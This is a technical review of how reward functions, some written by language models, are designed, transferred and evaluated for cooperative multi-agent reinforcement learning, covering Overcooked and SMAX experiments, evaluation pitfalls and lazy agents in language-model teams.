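In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to produce rewards that help new agents learn, using single agents in small grid worlds. They then swapped the left and right actions, and the up and down actions. New agents could still learn from the reward because it depended on how the state changed, not on which action changed it. Policies trained before the swap did poorly after it. The reward also helped agents that used a different learning algorithm. When neither the actions nor the learning algorithm changed, however, agents using the better of two policy-transfer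 methods did better than those learning from the reward, because they could already find their way around.

In *f-IRL* (2020), a policy transferred from an intact simulated walking robot to one with disabled legs scored −29.9. New policies trained on three learned rewards scored between 130 and 233, compared with 315.5 for the true reward. These figures are for the best training run of each method. In a small multi-agent example from *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adding an obstacle to a grid stopped one agent with a copied policy from reaching its goal. A reward inferred from the original behaviour transferred better, especially with more data.

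A reward can still depend on details of the setting it came from. Suppose a program gives each marine 0.1 points for every ally alive at the end of a battle, and a win is worth 1 point. With five marines, avoiding the fight earns at most 0.5 points, less than any win. With twenty marines, avoiding the fight earns 2 points, more than a win with fewer than ten survivors. A program that used the share of allies alive instead of the number would not have this problem.

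### How GARDEN develops a reward

Urgun defines a task family as a set of scenarios with the same task and rules but different layouts, team sizes or unit types. The study covers two families, with a separate program for each.

| Family | Development scenarios | Hidden scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Overcooked | Cramped Room, Coordination Ring, Bottleneck (an adapted layout) | Forced Coordination, Counter Circuit |
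| SMAX | 5 marines against 6, 8 mixed units against 9, 5 random units against 5 | 10 marines against 11, 10 random units against 10 |

The program does not receive the name of the scenario, but it could identify the scenario from the shape of the kitchen or the size of the team. A language model could therefore still write separate rules for each development scenario.

In GARDEN, the language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, works through a restricted command line. It can read the source code of the game, the learner and the native shaping, but the reward program it writes may not call the native shaping. It can also open training settings, learning curves, recorded episodes and checkpoints (saved copies of the trained networks), and write its own programs to analyse them. The model chooses what to measure, whereas Urgun and Gungor's earlier search always returned the same three incentive diagnostics.

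The search has three generations of two candidates each. The model writes each candidate in a separate session, with access to all results from earlier generations but not to the other session's work. In each session, the model may run up to two probes. A probe trains a new team on a draft reward for the full five million steps, in a development scenario that the model chooses. The model can therefore discard a bad draft before committing to a program, as it did with the draft that lost most battles of five marines against six.

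The system then trains a team on each committed program in all three development scenarios. A search needs at most 33 training runs, including those for the probes and the native baselines.

A fixed formula chooses the winner. Let J_m(R) be the average task return in scenario m of a team trained on program R, and let J_m^nat be the return with native shaping. The score is

S(R) = (1/3) Σ_m [J_m(R) − J_m^nat] / max(|J_m^nat|, 1).

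When the native return is above 1, as it normally is in Overcooked, each term is a relative improvement. In SMAX the return is a win rate, which cannot exceed 1, so each term is the difference in win rate.

The formula favours large relative gains in kitchens where native shaping does badly. Suppose native shaping earns 200, 100 and 40 points in three kitchens. If one program earns 220, 90 and 80 points, its score is (0.1 − 0.1 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.33. If another earns 270, 135 and 50 points, its score is (0.35 + 0.35 + 0.25)/3 ≈ 0.32. The first program ranks higher, although it does worse than native shaping in one kitchen and earns fewer points overall than the second program. Urgun considers a program's worst scenario only when two programs tie.

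Urgun then freezes the winning code and uses it to train new teams in the hidden scenarios. Ten teams train from random starting weights on each reward in each scenario.

### The unused pot

In Bottleneck, one of the development kitchens, a team trained on native shaping delivered about nine soups per episode. The model, which could choose its own evidence, wrote a program to analyse eight recorded episodes and found that the second pot had stayed empty in all of them.

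Nine soups need only 180 steps of cooking, so even the pot in use was cooking for less than half of each 400-step episode. With two pots, the cooks could fill one while the other was cooking. Native shaping gives them little reason to do this, since an onion earns 3 points in either pot. Returns, losses and episode lengths would not have revealed the problem.

The model then wrote a reward that accounted for what the kitchen needed, measured distances around walls, and shared some of the credit for production between the cooks. A team trained on it used both pots, and deliveries rose from nine to twelve. In a separate evaluation over 64 episodes, its return was 33.5% higher than with native shaping. These results come from one team, trained on a development draft rather than the program Urgun finally selected, and do not show which of the changes mattered.

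### Results in the hidden scenarios

The selected programs beat native shaping in all four hidden scenarios. The table gives averages over ten teams, with standard errors after the ± sign.

| Hidden scenario | Measure | Native shaping | GARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | Return, % of native | 100 ± 3.4 | 158.2 ± 6.8 |
| Counter Circuit | Return, % of native | 100 ± 4.3 | 152.5 ± 15.8 |
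| 10 marines against 11 | Win rate, % | 27.3 ± 1.0 | 96.1 ± 0.9 |
| 10 random units against 10 | Win rate, % | 74.6 ± 1.8 | 83.6 ± 0.9 |

Luck in training probably doesn't explain any of these gains, but the data are consistent with a gain in Counter Circuit of anywhere from about 20% to 85%. Urgun reports the Overcooked results only as percentages, so a gain of 58% could mean one extra soup per episode or several.

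Forced Coordination is the most interesting test of transfer because it requires handovers, which the cooks don't need in Cramped Room or Coordination Ring. Shared credit may explain the gain. If the selected program shared credit for production, as the Bottleneck draft did, the cook with the onions would receive some reward when its partner filled the pot. Under native shaping, it receives none for this. Urgun does not test this explanation.

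The SMAX test is narrower because both hidden battles are roughly double-sized versions of development battles, so it mainly tests whether a reward still works when team size changes. *The End of Reward Engineering* proposes an experiment on whether language-based rewards save more design effort as teams grow, but does not run it. GARDEN's results support reusing a reward only from five agents to ten.

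The hidden scenarios were also not entirely new. Urgun chose the training budget and the split between development and hidden scenarios after pilot runs, which had included one of the hidden SMAX battles. The language model had no access to the hidden scenarios during the search, but Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit are standard layouts that may well have been in its training data.

The native baseline in Overcooked may also have been weaker than usual, because Urgun did not gradually remove the shaping reward during training. If removing it gradually improves the final teams, GARDEN's advantage over the usual setup is smaller than the one in the table.

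The study also does not compare the transferred programs with rewards designed for the hidden scenarios, so it does not show how much performance a designer loses by skipping the new search. Urgun and Gungor did design rewards for Forced Coordination, but they compared them with no shaping, so the two sets of results cannot be used to measure this loss.

### What the wider access to evidence added

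Urgun ran two other searches on SMAX to test whether the model benefits from choosing its own evidence. Both kept the same initial source code, learner, selection formula, and number of candidates and probes, but the model could not use the command line or write analyses.

In the "fixed diagnostics" search, the model received the earlier designs and standard reports on returns, learning curves, episode lengths, losses, the randomness of the agents' actions and the shaping rewards. In the "Eureka-inspired" search, it revised the previous generation's best program using the task score and the values of the reward terms.

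| Method | 10 marines against 11 | 10 random units against 10 | Average win rate | Model calls | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native shaping | 27.3% | 74.6% | 51.0% | none | none |
| Eureka-inspired | 87.6% | 70.8% | 79.2% | 18 | 3.3 million |
| Fixed diagnostics | 91.2% | 77.1% | 84.2% | 18 | 3.5 million |
| GARDEN | 96.1% | 83.6% | 89.9% | 155 | 15.0 million |

With ten marines, the Eureka-inspired reward achieved most of the gain without GARDEN's extra access, raising the win rate from 27.3% to 87.6%. Native shaping evidently guided learning poorly in that battle.

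The methods differ more clearly in the random battles. The Eureka-inspired reward did 3.8 percentage points worse than native shaping, about twice the standard error of the difference, so the harm is likely but not certain. Fixed diagnostics did 2.5 points better than native shaping, but a difference that small could be chance. Only GARDEN clearly improved on native shaping. A reward can therefore be the best one found in a search over three scenarios and still bring no benefit in a fourth.

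Urgun ran each search only once, which makes GARDEN's lead of 5.7 points over fixed diagnostics hard to interpret. Training ten teams shows how much results vary under one reward, but not how much the rewards vary between searches. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) found that rewards vary a lot between searches. The average candidate in its experiments failed, and finding good ones took several runs. With six candidates per search, a second search with fixed diagnostics might have matched GARDEN.

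The model also made more than eight times as many calls in GARDEN and received over four times as much input. With the same effort, it might have written a better reward from the standard reports. Urgun acknowledges that the comparison varies access to evidence, use of past designs and effort together. A search with 155 calls but only the standard reports would help separate their effects.

Li and colleagues' experiments with ARBO, the agent that searches its own records, offer some indirect support for wider access. The search usually did best when the agent chose which past records to see, less well when an automatic retrieval rule chose them, and worst when the agent had no access to the full records. But Li and colleagues evaluated every reward on the task the agent wrote it for, so the experiments do not show that better access improves transfer.

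The extra calls are needed only once. If the program works in a new kitchen, the designer can skip the search there, including its training runs.

### Where transfer breaks down

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) made the comparison that GARDEN lacks, but with a single agent and no language model. A search adjusted twelve numbers in a reward for four general events: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing a door or box. Metoyer selected a reward using two tasks with a key and a door, then tested it unchanged on a third task with several doors.

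The transferred reward raised the success rate, averaged over the whole of training, from 0.004 with the task reward alone to 0.457. A novelty bonus raised it only to 0.064. But a hand-designed reward, with events chosen to suit the third task, reached 0.768. Agents trained on the hand-designed reward solved the task in all 20 runs, while agents trained on the transferred reward solved it in only 4.

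Metoyer suggests a reason but does not test it. The transferred reward gives the agent a bonus only for the first door or box it opens or closes in an episode. That suits a task with one important door. With several doors, the agent may use up the bonus before it reaches the locked door in front of its goal.

A second experiment changed the rules of one of the original tasks. The generated reward gives the agent credit for reducing four internal "needs", each linked to one of the events. Metoyer added a free action that set all four needs to zero. New agents averaged a success rate of 0.136 with this action available and 0.829 without it. Agents trained on the task reward alone had averaged 0.286, so the generated reward, which had helped before, now lowered performance. The search could not have guarded against this shortcut, because it tested candidate rewards only in environments without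 the action.

The same could happen in a version of Overcooked where cooks could take onions back out of a pot. A bonus for filling the pot is fairly safe under the normal rules, but here cooks could earn it repeatedly by removing an onion and putting it back. GARDEN's hidden scenarios follow the same rules as the rest of their family, so its results don't show how well generated rewards handle rule changes like this one.

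Metoyer's search also shows that development scores can be misleading. The three best candidates from one search method all scored higher than the three best from random search, but the order reversed when Metoyer retrained the candidates with new random seeds. That search used three seeds per task, whereas GARDEN's development scores come from one.

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged in a new setting, although a poorly suited potential may slow learning. GARDEN's free-form programs lack this guarantee. In *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019) learned a potential function from many related tasks and used it unchanged on new ones. A potential trained on 4,000 random mazes with obstacles helped new agents learn faster in mazes they had not seen. In a pole-balancing task, a potential learned with two possible pushes also helped agents that could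 vary the force and used a different learning algorithm.

Learned rewards without this guarantee can transfer too, at least between similar tasks. *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (2024) reports that a reward network worked in unseen environments drawn from the same distribution as its training tasks.

The choice of development scenarios probably matters as well. Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) explain in *GIFT* that rewards learned from demonstrations often fail in new environments because they pick up coincidences in the training data. *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (2024) found that a reward learned on a single task could not teach a new agent the desired behaviour even on that task, and proposed learning from several tasks at once.

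More scenarios help only if they differ in relevant ways. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier work showing that inferred rewards can transfer if the demonstrations come from environments where the same actions have different enough effects. Its method chooses the environments that most reduce uncertainty about the reward, so it needs far fewer demonstrations. All three studies infer rewards from behaviour, so their findings may not apply to code written by a language model. Urgun could test this directly by developing a program on one scenario and comparing it in the hidden battles with the program developed on three scenarios.

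## How should a reward-design method be tested?

After GARDEN selected a reward program, Urgun trained ten new teams on it and reported their results instead of the score that won the search. A winning score usually overstates how good the program is, because it is partly due to luck.

### The winner's luck

Suppose a search tries eight equally good reward programs and trains one team on each. The scores still differ, because every team starts from random weights and explores at random. If the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the highest of the eight is on average 1.42σ above the programs' true quality. With 16 candidates the expected gap is 1.77σ, and with the 128 that ARBO's comparison allowed it is about 2.6σ.

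In GARDEN's two test kitchens, σ was roughly 11% to 33% of the average return. With that much noise, the best of eight equally good programs would look 16% to 47% better than it is. Urgun and Gungor tried eight programs on each layout, with one team per program, so a gain like their 27% in Cramped Room needs to be confirmed with new teams.

Real candidates do differ in quality, sometimes enormously. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares reward-search methods on simulated robots, shows one round of Eureka in which eight rewards for pressing a button led to success rates from 0% to 89%. Some of the winner's lead is then real. Let τ be the standard deviation of the candidates' true quality. On average, the real share of the winner's lead is

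τ² / (τ² + σ²).

If τ = σ, the best of eight candidates appears 2.01σ better than the average candidate but is only 1.01σ better, so half of its lead disappears when somebody trains new teams on it. The final score should come only from those new teams, because averaging in the winning run as one of ten would keep a tenth of the bias.

Training one team per candidate can be a sensible way to search, as long as nobody reports the winning run as the result. With a budget of eight runs and τ = σ, trying eight candidates once each yields a winner whose true quality is 1.01σ above average, compared with 0.84σ for four candidates with two runs each.

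Reporting a team's best score during training creates the same bias. In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) recommend keeping the best policy found during training and then retesting it on 320 episodes, ten times the usual number.

Comparing search methods, rather than single rewards, also requires running each method several times. *A Bird's-Eye View* ran each method ten times per task on two robot benchmarks and five times per task on two others, with the same language model for every method and the same learner within each benchmark. Of six published methods, REvolve did best on three of the four benchmarks, and none of the other five consistently beat another. In ARBO's comparison, REvolve had ranked below Eureka.

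The same study also switched 30 design choices on or off individually, and only four clearly helped:

- showing the language model the last four turns of its conversation
- summarising the feedback
- scoring candidates by task success
- evaluating each policy at the point in training where its own reward peaked

Many of the other components had looked useful in the papers that introduced them. A new component for teams, such as the incentive diagnostics, could easily look useful at first and later turn out not to be.

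### What should a generated reward have to beat?

Training a team on the task reward alone shows whether the task needs shaping. In Overcooked, a stronger and more relevant baseline is the environment's built-in shaping reward, faded out on its usual schedule. The fading matters because cooks who keep earning reward for intermediate steps long after learning them can get stuck in a policy that serves fewer soups.

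The weight given to each reward also matters. In GARDEN, Urgun multiplied the generated rewards by 0.1 in Overcooked and 0.01 in SMAX, but used native shaping at full strength. This may have been fair, since the rewards may have had different scales. Still, a thorough attempt to get the best out of native shaping would test several weights and fading schedules. GARDEN's search used up to 33 training runs, enough to try 11 such settings in each of three development kitchens. Gorsane and colleagues recommend giving every baseline the same computing budget for tuning.

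A test should also check whether the feedback helped. Even without feedback, doubling the number of candidates from four to eight raises the expected best score from 1.03 to 1.42 standard deviations above the average. In a fair control, the language model therefore writes the same number of programs all at once, with no results from earlier attempts.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* ran this control with Eureka on ten robot-arm tasks. With 16 candidates, the number of rounds made little difference on seven tasks. On the three harder ones (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object), a single round without feedback did worst. With 80 candidates, one round of 80 did at least as well on average as five rounds of 16. Feedback seems to be most useful when the task is hard and there are few candidates. Both conditions may well hold for team tasks, but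 neither of Urgun's studies nor LLM-ALSO includes this control.

### Counting every training run

The final training run is often a small part of the total computation a method uses. The table shows how Wu and colleagues allocate training steps, in millions, in LLM-ALSO. The longer profile applies only to MAPPO on the 15 × 15 map.

| Use | Short profile | Longer profile |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic run without shaping | 2.05 | 10 |
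| Six initial candidates | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Fourteen trial branches | 4.2 | 7 |
| Search in total | 11.35 | 22.1 |
| Final run | 2.05 | 10 |

Some steps appear twice in this table, because the final run continues from a team already trained for about 800,000 steps and includes any trial branch the system adopts. Even so, the search in the short profile uses several times as many steps as the run it improves. The team without shaping gets 2.05 million steps and no search. The baseline in which a single language model picks a fixed reward gets the same 5.1 million steps of initial search, but no additional steps to match those used in the trial branches.

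With QMIX on the simplest foraging task, LLM-ALSO only made learning faster. Using over 11 million steps to shorten a run of 2 million makes little sense unless the reward is reused. The case for LLM-ALSO is stronger on the 15 × 15 map, where it also reached a higher score. A fair test there would train the team without shaping for as many steps as the search and final run combined.

Reusing a reward program can justify a much larger search. GARDEN's 33 runs of 5 million steps total 165 million steps. If the resulting program halved the training time in each new kitchen, it would save 2.5 million steps per run, and the savings would equal the steps used in the search after 66 runs. The search could be worthwhile sooner if the program produced teams that no amount of training with native shaping would match.

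Studies should also report compute in units that can be compared across papers. Urgun and Gungor trained each candidate for 21 iterations, or 168 iterations per layout, but do not say how many game steps an iteration contains, so their compute budget cannot be compared with GARDEN's or LLM-ALSO's.

### How many teams, and how many episodes?

Gorsane and colleagues surveyed 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning published between 2016 and 2022 and found that a third gave no measure of uncertainty. Reported results for QMIX on the same StarCraft map differed widely, even between papers that used the same version of the game and trained for the same time. Gorsane and colleagues propose a protocol with ten training runs per method, 32 evaluation episodes every 10,000 steps, and 95% confidence intervals.

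Training runs and evaluation episodes reduce different kinds of noise. Suppose that returns vary between teams with a standard deviation of 20 points, and between one team's episodes with a standard deviation of 25. With R teams and E episodes per team, the standard error of the average is

√(20²/R + 25²/(R × E)).

Ten teams playing 32 episodes each give a standard error of 6.5 points, compared with 20.0 points for one team playing all 320 episodes.

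Three teams is also a small sample. If the standard deviation between teams is 15% of the average, a 95% confidence interval extends about 37% either side of the average with three teams, 19% with five and 11% with ten. The interval for the difference between two rewards, each tested this way, is wider.

Evaluation alone can leave a score too uncertain to rank close competitors. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026), an audit of a multi-agent cyber-defence benchmark, re-evaluated one published defender without retraining it, using four random seeds and 100 episodes per seed. The average score was −131.34, with a 95% interval from −140.61 to −122.08. The top two entries on the benchmark's leaderboard are only 4.65 points apart.

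To combine results from several tasks, Gorsane and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the scores. They calculate its confidence interval with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random sets of runs from the original ones, allowing repeats, and records how much the result varies. The interquartile mean limits the effect of one unusual run, but in reward design that run may be important. If nine teams score 150 and one scores zero, the ordinary mean is 135 and the interquartile mean is 150. A designer would want to know that the reward failed for one team in ten, so it is better to publish the individual scores as well.

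### Rewards that suit only one learner

A reward can look good because it happens to suit the algorithm used to test it. Suppose a cook can earn a distracting bonus of 1 point immediately, while a soup worth 20 points is 40 steps away. With a discount factor of 0.99, the soup is worth 20 × 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 13.4 points to the cook now, far more than the bonus. With a discount factor of 0.9, the soup is worth only about 0.3 points, so the cook prefers the bonus.

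*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) measured how common such dependence is. The experiment used a single agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it was not thirsty, and its score was the number of steps it spent not hungry. Each reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

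They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by the agents' scores. Then they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The rank correlation was 0.07, so the two rankings agreed on the order of only about 54% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11. With neural-network learners and a smaller set of 107 rewards, the correlation was 0.25 between PPO and A2C, and −0.04 between PPO and DDQN.

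Booth and colleagues then took the reward whose results differed most between the two discount factors and trained 1,000 more agents with each factor. This guards against the possibility that the large difference arose by chance. The difference remained, with average scores roughly seven times as high at the discount factor of 0.8.

The low correlations probably overstate the problem somewhat. Each score was an average of only ten runs, so it was noisy, and noise pulls correlations towards zero. The scores were also totals over all of training, so they reflect how fast agents learned as well as how good they became.

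In the same study, 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning designed rewards for this task. Of the 22 whose choices could be checked for overfitting, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This criterion is loose, since a difference on one algorithm is enough to meet it. More worryingly, 16 of the 30 final rewards were wrong for the task when food and water were far apart. One gave 0.3 points per step for being hungry but not thirsty, and the best policy under it was to drink forever. A reward written by one expert is therefore not a very demanding baseline.

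Later work on single agents supports the basic finding. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) found that the best learner settings depend on the reward's weights and vice versa. Tuning both together matched or beat tuning them separately, and gave more consistent policies. *A Bird's-Eye View* used a modest learner on its robot-arm tasks because a stronger one solves several of them under almost any reasonable reward. So the advantage of a carefully designed reward may shrink as learners improve.

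There is little evidence on whether a reward found with one learning algorithm works with another when training teams. Wu and colleagues used both QMIX and MAPPO, but they ran a separate search for each, so their results don't show whether a reward found with one works with the other. Both of Urgun's studies used only MAPPO. Since GARDEN's program stays fixed after the search, training QMIX teams on it would be a simple test.

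### Familiar maps

The choice of scenarios can determine which method wins. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the original StarCraft benchmark data, which covered four algorithms on 14 maps. Across all 14 maps, QMIX beat VDN. They then picked two easy, two medium and two hard maps, a typical selection in published papers. On those six, the final results of QMIX and VDN no longer differed, and VDN appeared to learn faster. There are 3,003 ways to choose six maps from 14, so a researcher who chooses after seeing the results has many chances to find a set that favours their method. Gorsane and colleagues want the benchmark's designers to fix the set in advance.

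Old StarCraft maps are also poor tests for comparing good methods, because by 2021 the best published win rates on most of the 14 popular maps were close to 100%. SMACv2, the successor to the original StarCraft benchmark, generates new battles to stop teams from winning with memorised moves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes SMACv2 as a stronger test of generalisation and warns that apparent gains in multi-agent learning can come from a particular map, team size, reward shaping or random seed.

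It helps to test a method in both fixed and random battles. GARDEN's advantage over native shaping was much smaller in its random test battle than in its fixed one, although the two battles also differ in other ways.

New kitchens would also rule out the possibility that a language model already knows the layouts from its training data. The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge, a benchmark that Urgun cites, evaluates cooks in unseen kitchens and with unfamiliar partners.

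A test in a new scenario can still mislead if its score doesn't measure the intended behavior. In *A Bird's-Eye View*, two of the researchers watched recordings of trained robots. Nine of the 67 humanoid recordings earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, but the researchers judged all nine unnatural. In a simulated care task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

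Watching recordings is just as useful for teams, because the return may not reveal an idle cook or a blocked corridor. It matters more when the search also generates its own score, as in the system by Cardenoso and Caarls, which derives performance measures from a written description of the task. The final test then needs a measure that the search did not produce.

### Unfamiliar partners

Carroll and colleagues' tests with a model of human play showed that a cooking agent can get a high return with its training partner without being useful to a different partner.

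Researchers who have already trained ten teams can check this without more training by pairing a cook from one team with a cook from another. Suppose five teams in Coordination Ring have learned to walk clockwise and five anticlockwise. Each team does well on its own, but 25 of the 45 possible pairs of teams combine opposite directions, so most pairs of cooks from different teams would collide.

The reward program can affect this result. If it gives a small bonus for clockwise movement, all ten teams may learn to move clockwise and work well together in every combination. They would still collide with a person who walks the other way. Mixing teams is a useful first check, but a reward for agents that will work with people also needs a test with people, ideally ones who have not seen the agents before.

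### Which conditions have the studies met?

The table covers three studies in which language models designed rewards for teams.

| Condition | Urgun and Gungor | LLM-ALSO | GARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| New teams trained on the winner | No | No, the final run continues from the search | Yes, ten per scenario |
| Baseline without shaping | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hand-written shaping as baseline | No | Yes, best of three settings | Yes, but without fading |
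| Same number of candidates without feedback | No | No | No |
| Search compute matched | No | Only the initial search, for one baseline | Only training runs, between search methods |
| Several independent searches | No | Not stated | No |
| Same reward tested with another learner | No | No | No |
| Scenarios hidden during the search | No | No | Yes, four |
| New partners or people | No | No | No |

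## Do the same failures appear in teams of language models?

Researchers and companies now use reinforcement learning to train language models that work in teams. One model might plan the solution to a maths problem while another does the calculations, or one might divide a research question among dozens of others. The agents exchange text, but this is still cooperative multi-agent learning, because each agent acts on its own view of the task and the team usually gets one reward for the joint result.

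### How language models train together

In a method called ReMA, two agents, a planner and a reasoner, take turns. The planner reads a maths problem and writes an instruction, and the reasoner carries it out and replies. This repeats until the planner asks for a final answer. A program checks that answer, and both agents receive the same reward. Each agent's action is a whole message, and its observation is the conversation so far. Both agents are the same network with different standing instructions.

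Teams of language models usually learn with a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no critic. The team attempts the same problem several times. GRPO takes each attempt's reward, subtracts the average reward across the attempts, and rescales the result to get the attempt's advantage. Suppose a team earns 1 point for each right attempt and gets 2 of 8 right. The average is 0.25, so before rescaling, a right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and a wrong one has −0.25. GRPO makes every message in a right attempt more likely, including a blank reply from the reasoner if the planner solved the problem anyway.

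Longer tasks make credit assignment harder. Agents that browse the web or write software often take 10 to 100 turns or more. Chenchen Zhang (2026) points out in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment, that one wrong tool call at turn 3 then gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. The survey covers work up to July 2026, and only 4 of its 56 core methods are for multi-agent systems.

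### A reasoner that stopped reasoning

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found lazy agents in teams trained with ReMA. The reasoner often gave a blank reply or summarised what the planner had written, and the planner did nearly all the work. This surprised them because the agents take turns, so a blank reply leaves the planner with less to build on and should hurt the reasoner's own later moves.

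To measure each agent's influence, the researchers blocked the model from attending to one message in a conversation and recorded how much its predictions for the next message changed. Both agents had substantial influence in the untrained team, but after training the reasoner had far less than the planner.

They also measured accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

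| Team | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.0% |
| Trained with ReMA | 74.4% |
| Trained with ReMA, with instructions against trivial replies | 75.6% |
| Trained with the researchers' remedy | 78.4% |

The drop from 75.0% to 74.4% is a difference of only three problems, which is smaller than the sampling error of about 1.9 percentage points. The loss of influence is therefore much better evidence of laziness than the loss of accuracy. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, also trained a pair of agents from this model on a shared reward, and the pair's accuracy rose from 74.4% to 75.4%.

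Averaged over seven maths benchmarks, the ReMA team scored 52.0%, while a single model trained with GRPO scored 55.1%. Training had raised the team's score from 50.2%, but not enough to justify a second agent.

### How the training objective can favour short exchanges

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to a detail of the learner. ReMA divides the update from each attempt by its number of turns, where a turn is one planner message and the reply. The update from attempt i is

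(1/T_i) · Σ_t u_i,t,

where T_i is the number of turns and u_i,t is the update from turn t. The division keeps long conversations from dominating the training.

Suppose the planner has written a good opening instruction, and the team will reach the right answer whatever the reasoner does next. If the reasoner sends a blank reply, the planner does the calculation itself and the conversation ends after 2 turns. If the reasoner works through the problem and raises a doubt, the conversation takes 4 turns. Both attempts receive the same reward, so suppose both have an advantage of 0.5. Dividing by the number of turns gives the blank reply 0.5/2 = 0.25 and the worked reply 0.5/4 = 0.125. The algorithm therefore reinforces the blank reply twice as strongly, and since the probabilities of all replies add up to 1, the blank reply becomes more likely at the expense of the worked one.

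For failed attempts, the division has the opposite effect. With an advantage of −0.5, the blank gets −0.25 and the worked reply −0.125. The formula therefore penalises the shorter failure more heavily, although Zhang and colleagues write that it gets the lighter penalty. If short and long exchanges succeed equally often on a problem, the pushes cancel on average over all attempts. The bias towards short exchanges therefore appears mainly at points where the team is doing better than its average, such as after a good instruction. This is still a plausible origin for laziness, because a blank reply does the least harm at those points. Early in training, conversations with a lazy agent did have fewer turns.

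The bias here comes from how the learner weights the two exchanges, not from an added reward. Both exchanges earn the same for a right answer, so checking the reward program for loopholes would not reveal the bias, and potential-based shaping would not remove it. A designer who finds a lazy agent should examine the learner as well as the reward.

### Rewarding influence

The remedy removes the division and adds two terms to the advantage of each message. One is the message's influence,

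ln p(next message | full history) − ln p(next message | history without this message).

If the planner's next message has a probability of 0.08 with the reasoner's reply and 0.02 without it, the reply's influence is ln(0.08/0.02) ≈ 1.39. A blank reply has an influence near zero. The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would give influential messages negative values. This is probably a misprint, since a higher value means more influence everywhere else in the paper.

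A single conversation gives a noisy estimate of a message's influence, and the estimate also depends on wording. The method therefore groups messages with nearly the same meaning from different attempts and averages their influence. This avoids generating extra continuations, which would be too slow during training.

The other term scores restarts, in which the reasoner produces a marker to discard its earlier replies and begin again from the planner's instructions. The reasoner gains a point if discarding those replies makes a right final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely, and loses a point in the opposite cases. The method puts all the terms on a common scale, then gives the influence and restart terms a weight of 0.1 each and the outcome a weight of 1.

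The table shows what happened when the researchers left out one part at a time.

| Version | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Gaokao 2023 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReMA | 13.3% | 50.0% | 57.9% | 42.6% |
| Full remedy | 20.0% | 62.5% | 65.2% | 52.3% |
| With the division by turns | 13.3% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 47.9% |
| Without the influence term | 13.3% | 52.5% | 63.4% | 45.3% |
| Without restarts | 16.7% | 57.5% | 63.9% | 50.6% |

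Each part of the remedy seems to help, and removing the division alone is not enough. The AIME scores are weak evidence, because 13.3% and 20.0% are 4 and 6 problems out of 30. The full remedy averaged 58.4% over all seven benchmarks, better than both the ReMA team and the single model. With a 14-billion-parameter model, it scored 62.5%, compared with 58.1% for the single model.

Some of the gain may have other causes. The remedied team first learned from example conversations into which GPT-4o had inserted errors and restarts. The training problems may also have differed, since the paper names different problem sets for the influence experiment and the main comparison. However, ReMA's MATH500 score is 74.4% in both experiments.

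The influence term is an auxiliary reward that agents could exploit, because a confident wrong calculation can influence the planner as much as a correct one. The term's small weight limits this risk. But because the agents are trained to increase influence, a rise in it is not independent proof of better teamwork.

### Credit by removing an agent

Li and colleagues measure usefulness more directly. In their two-agent team, a Thinker writes out some reasoning and a Solver then gives the final answer. Their method, Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization (CCPO), also has the Solver answer without the Thinker. The Thinker's credit is

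Δ = R_joint − R_solo,

which is a difference reward. With 1 point for a right answer, the Thinker gets 1 if the team is right and the Solver alone is wrong, 0 if both are right, and −1 if the Thinker's text turned a right answer into a wrong one. Under a shared reward, it would get 1 point whenever the team was right, even if the Solver had ignored it. Removing the Solver would leave no answer at all, so the Solver instead learns from a mixture of the team and solo results.

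The table gives accuracy on MATH500 with GRPO as the learner.

| Model | Untrained | Shared reward | CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 54.0% | 60.0% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.2% | 51.8% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.4% | 75.4% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 46.4% | 78.0% | 79.4% |

CCPO scored higher than the shared reward for all four models, by 1.0 to 2.2 points. On the other benchmarks, it scored higher in 9 of 14 comparisons. Some of the losses were large. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 57.5% to 45.0% on AMC 2023, though this is a difference of only five problems out of 40. With a different learner, CCPO also lowered the Olmo 3 model's MATH500 score from 87.0% to 84.4%. CCPO's extra solo answers need more computation, which the shared-reward teams did not get. These results are modest evidence that CCPO has a small benefit.

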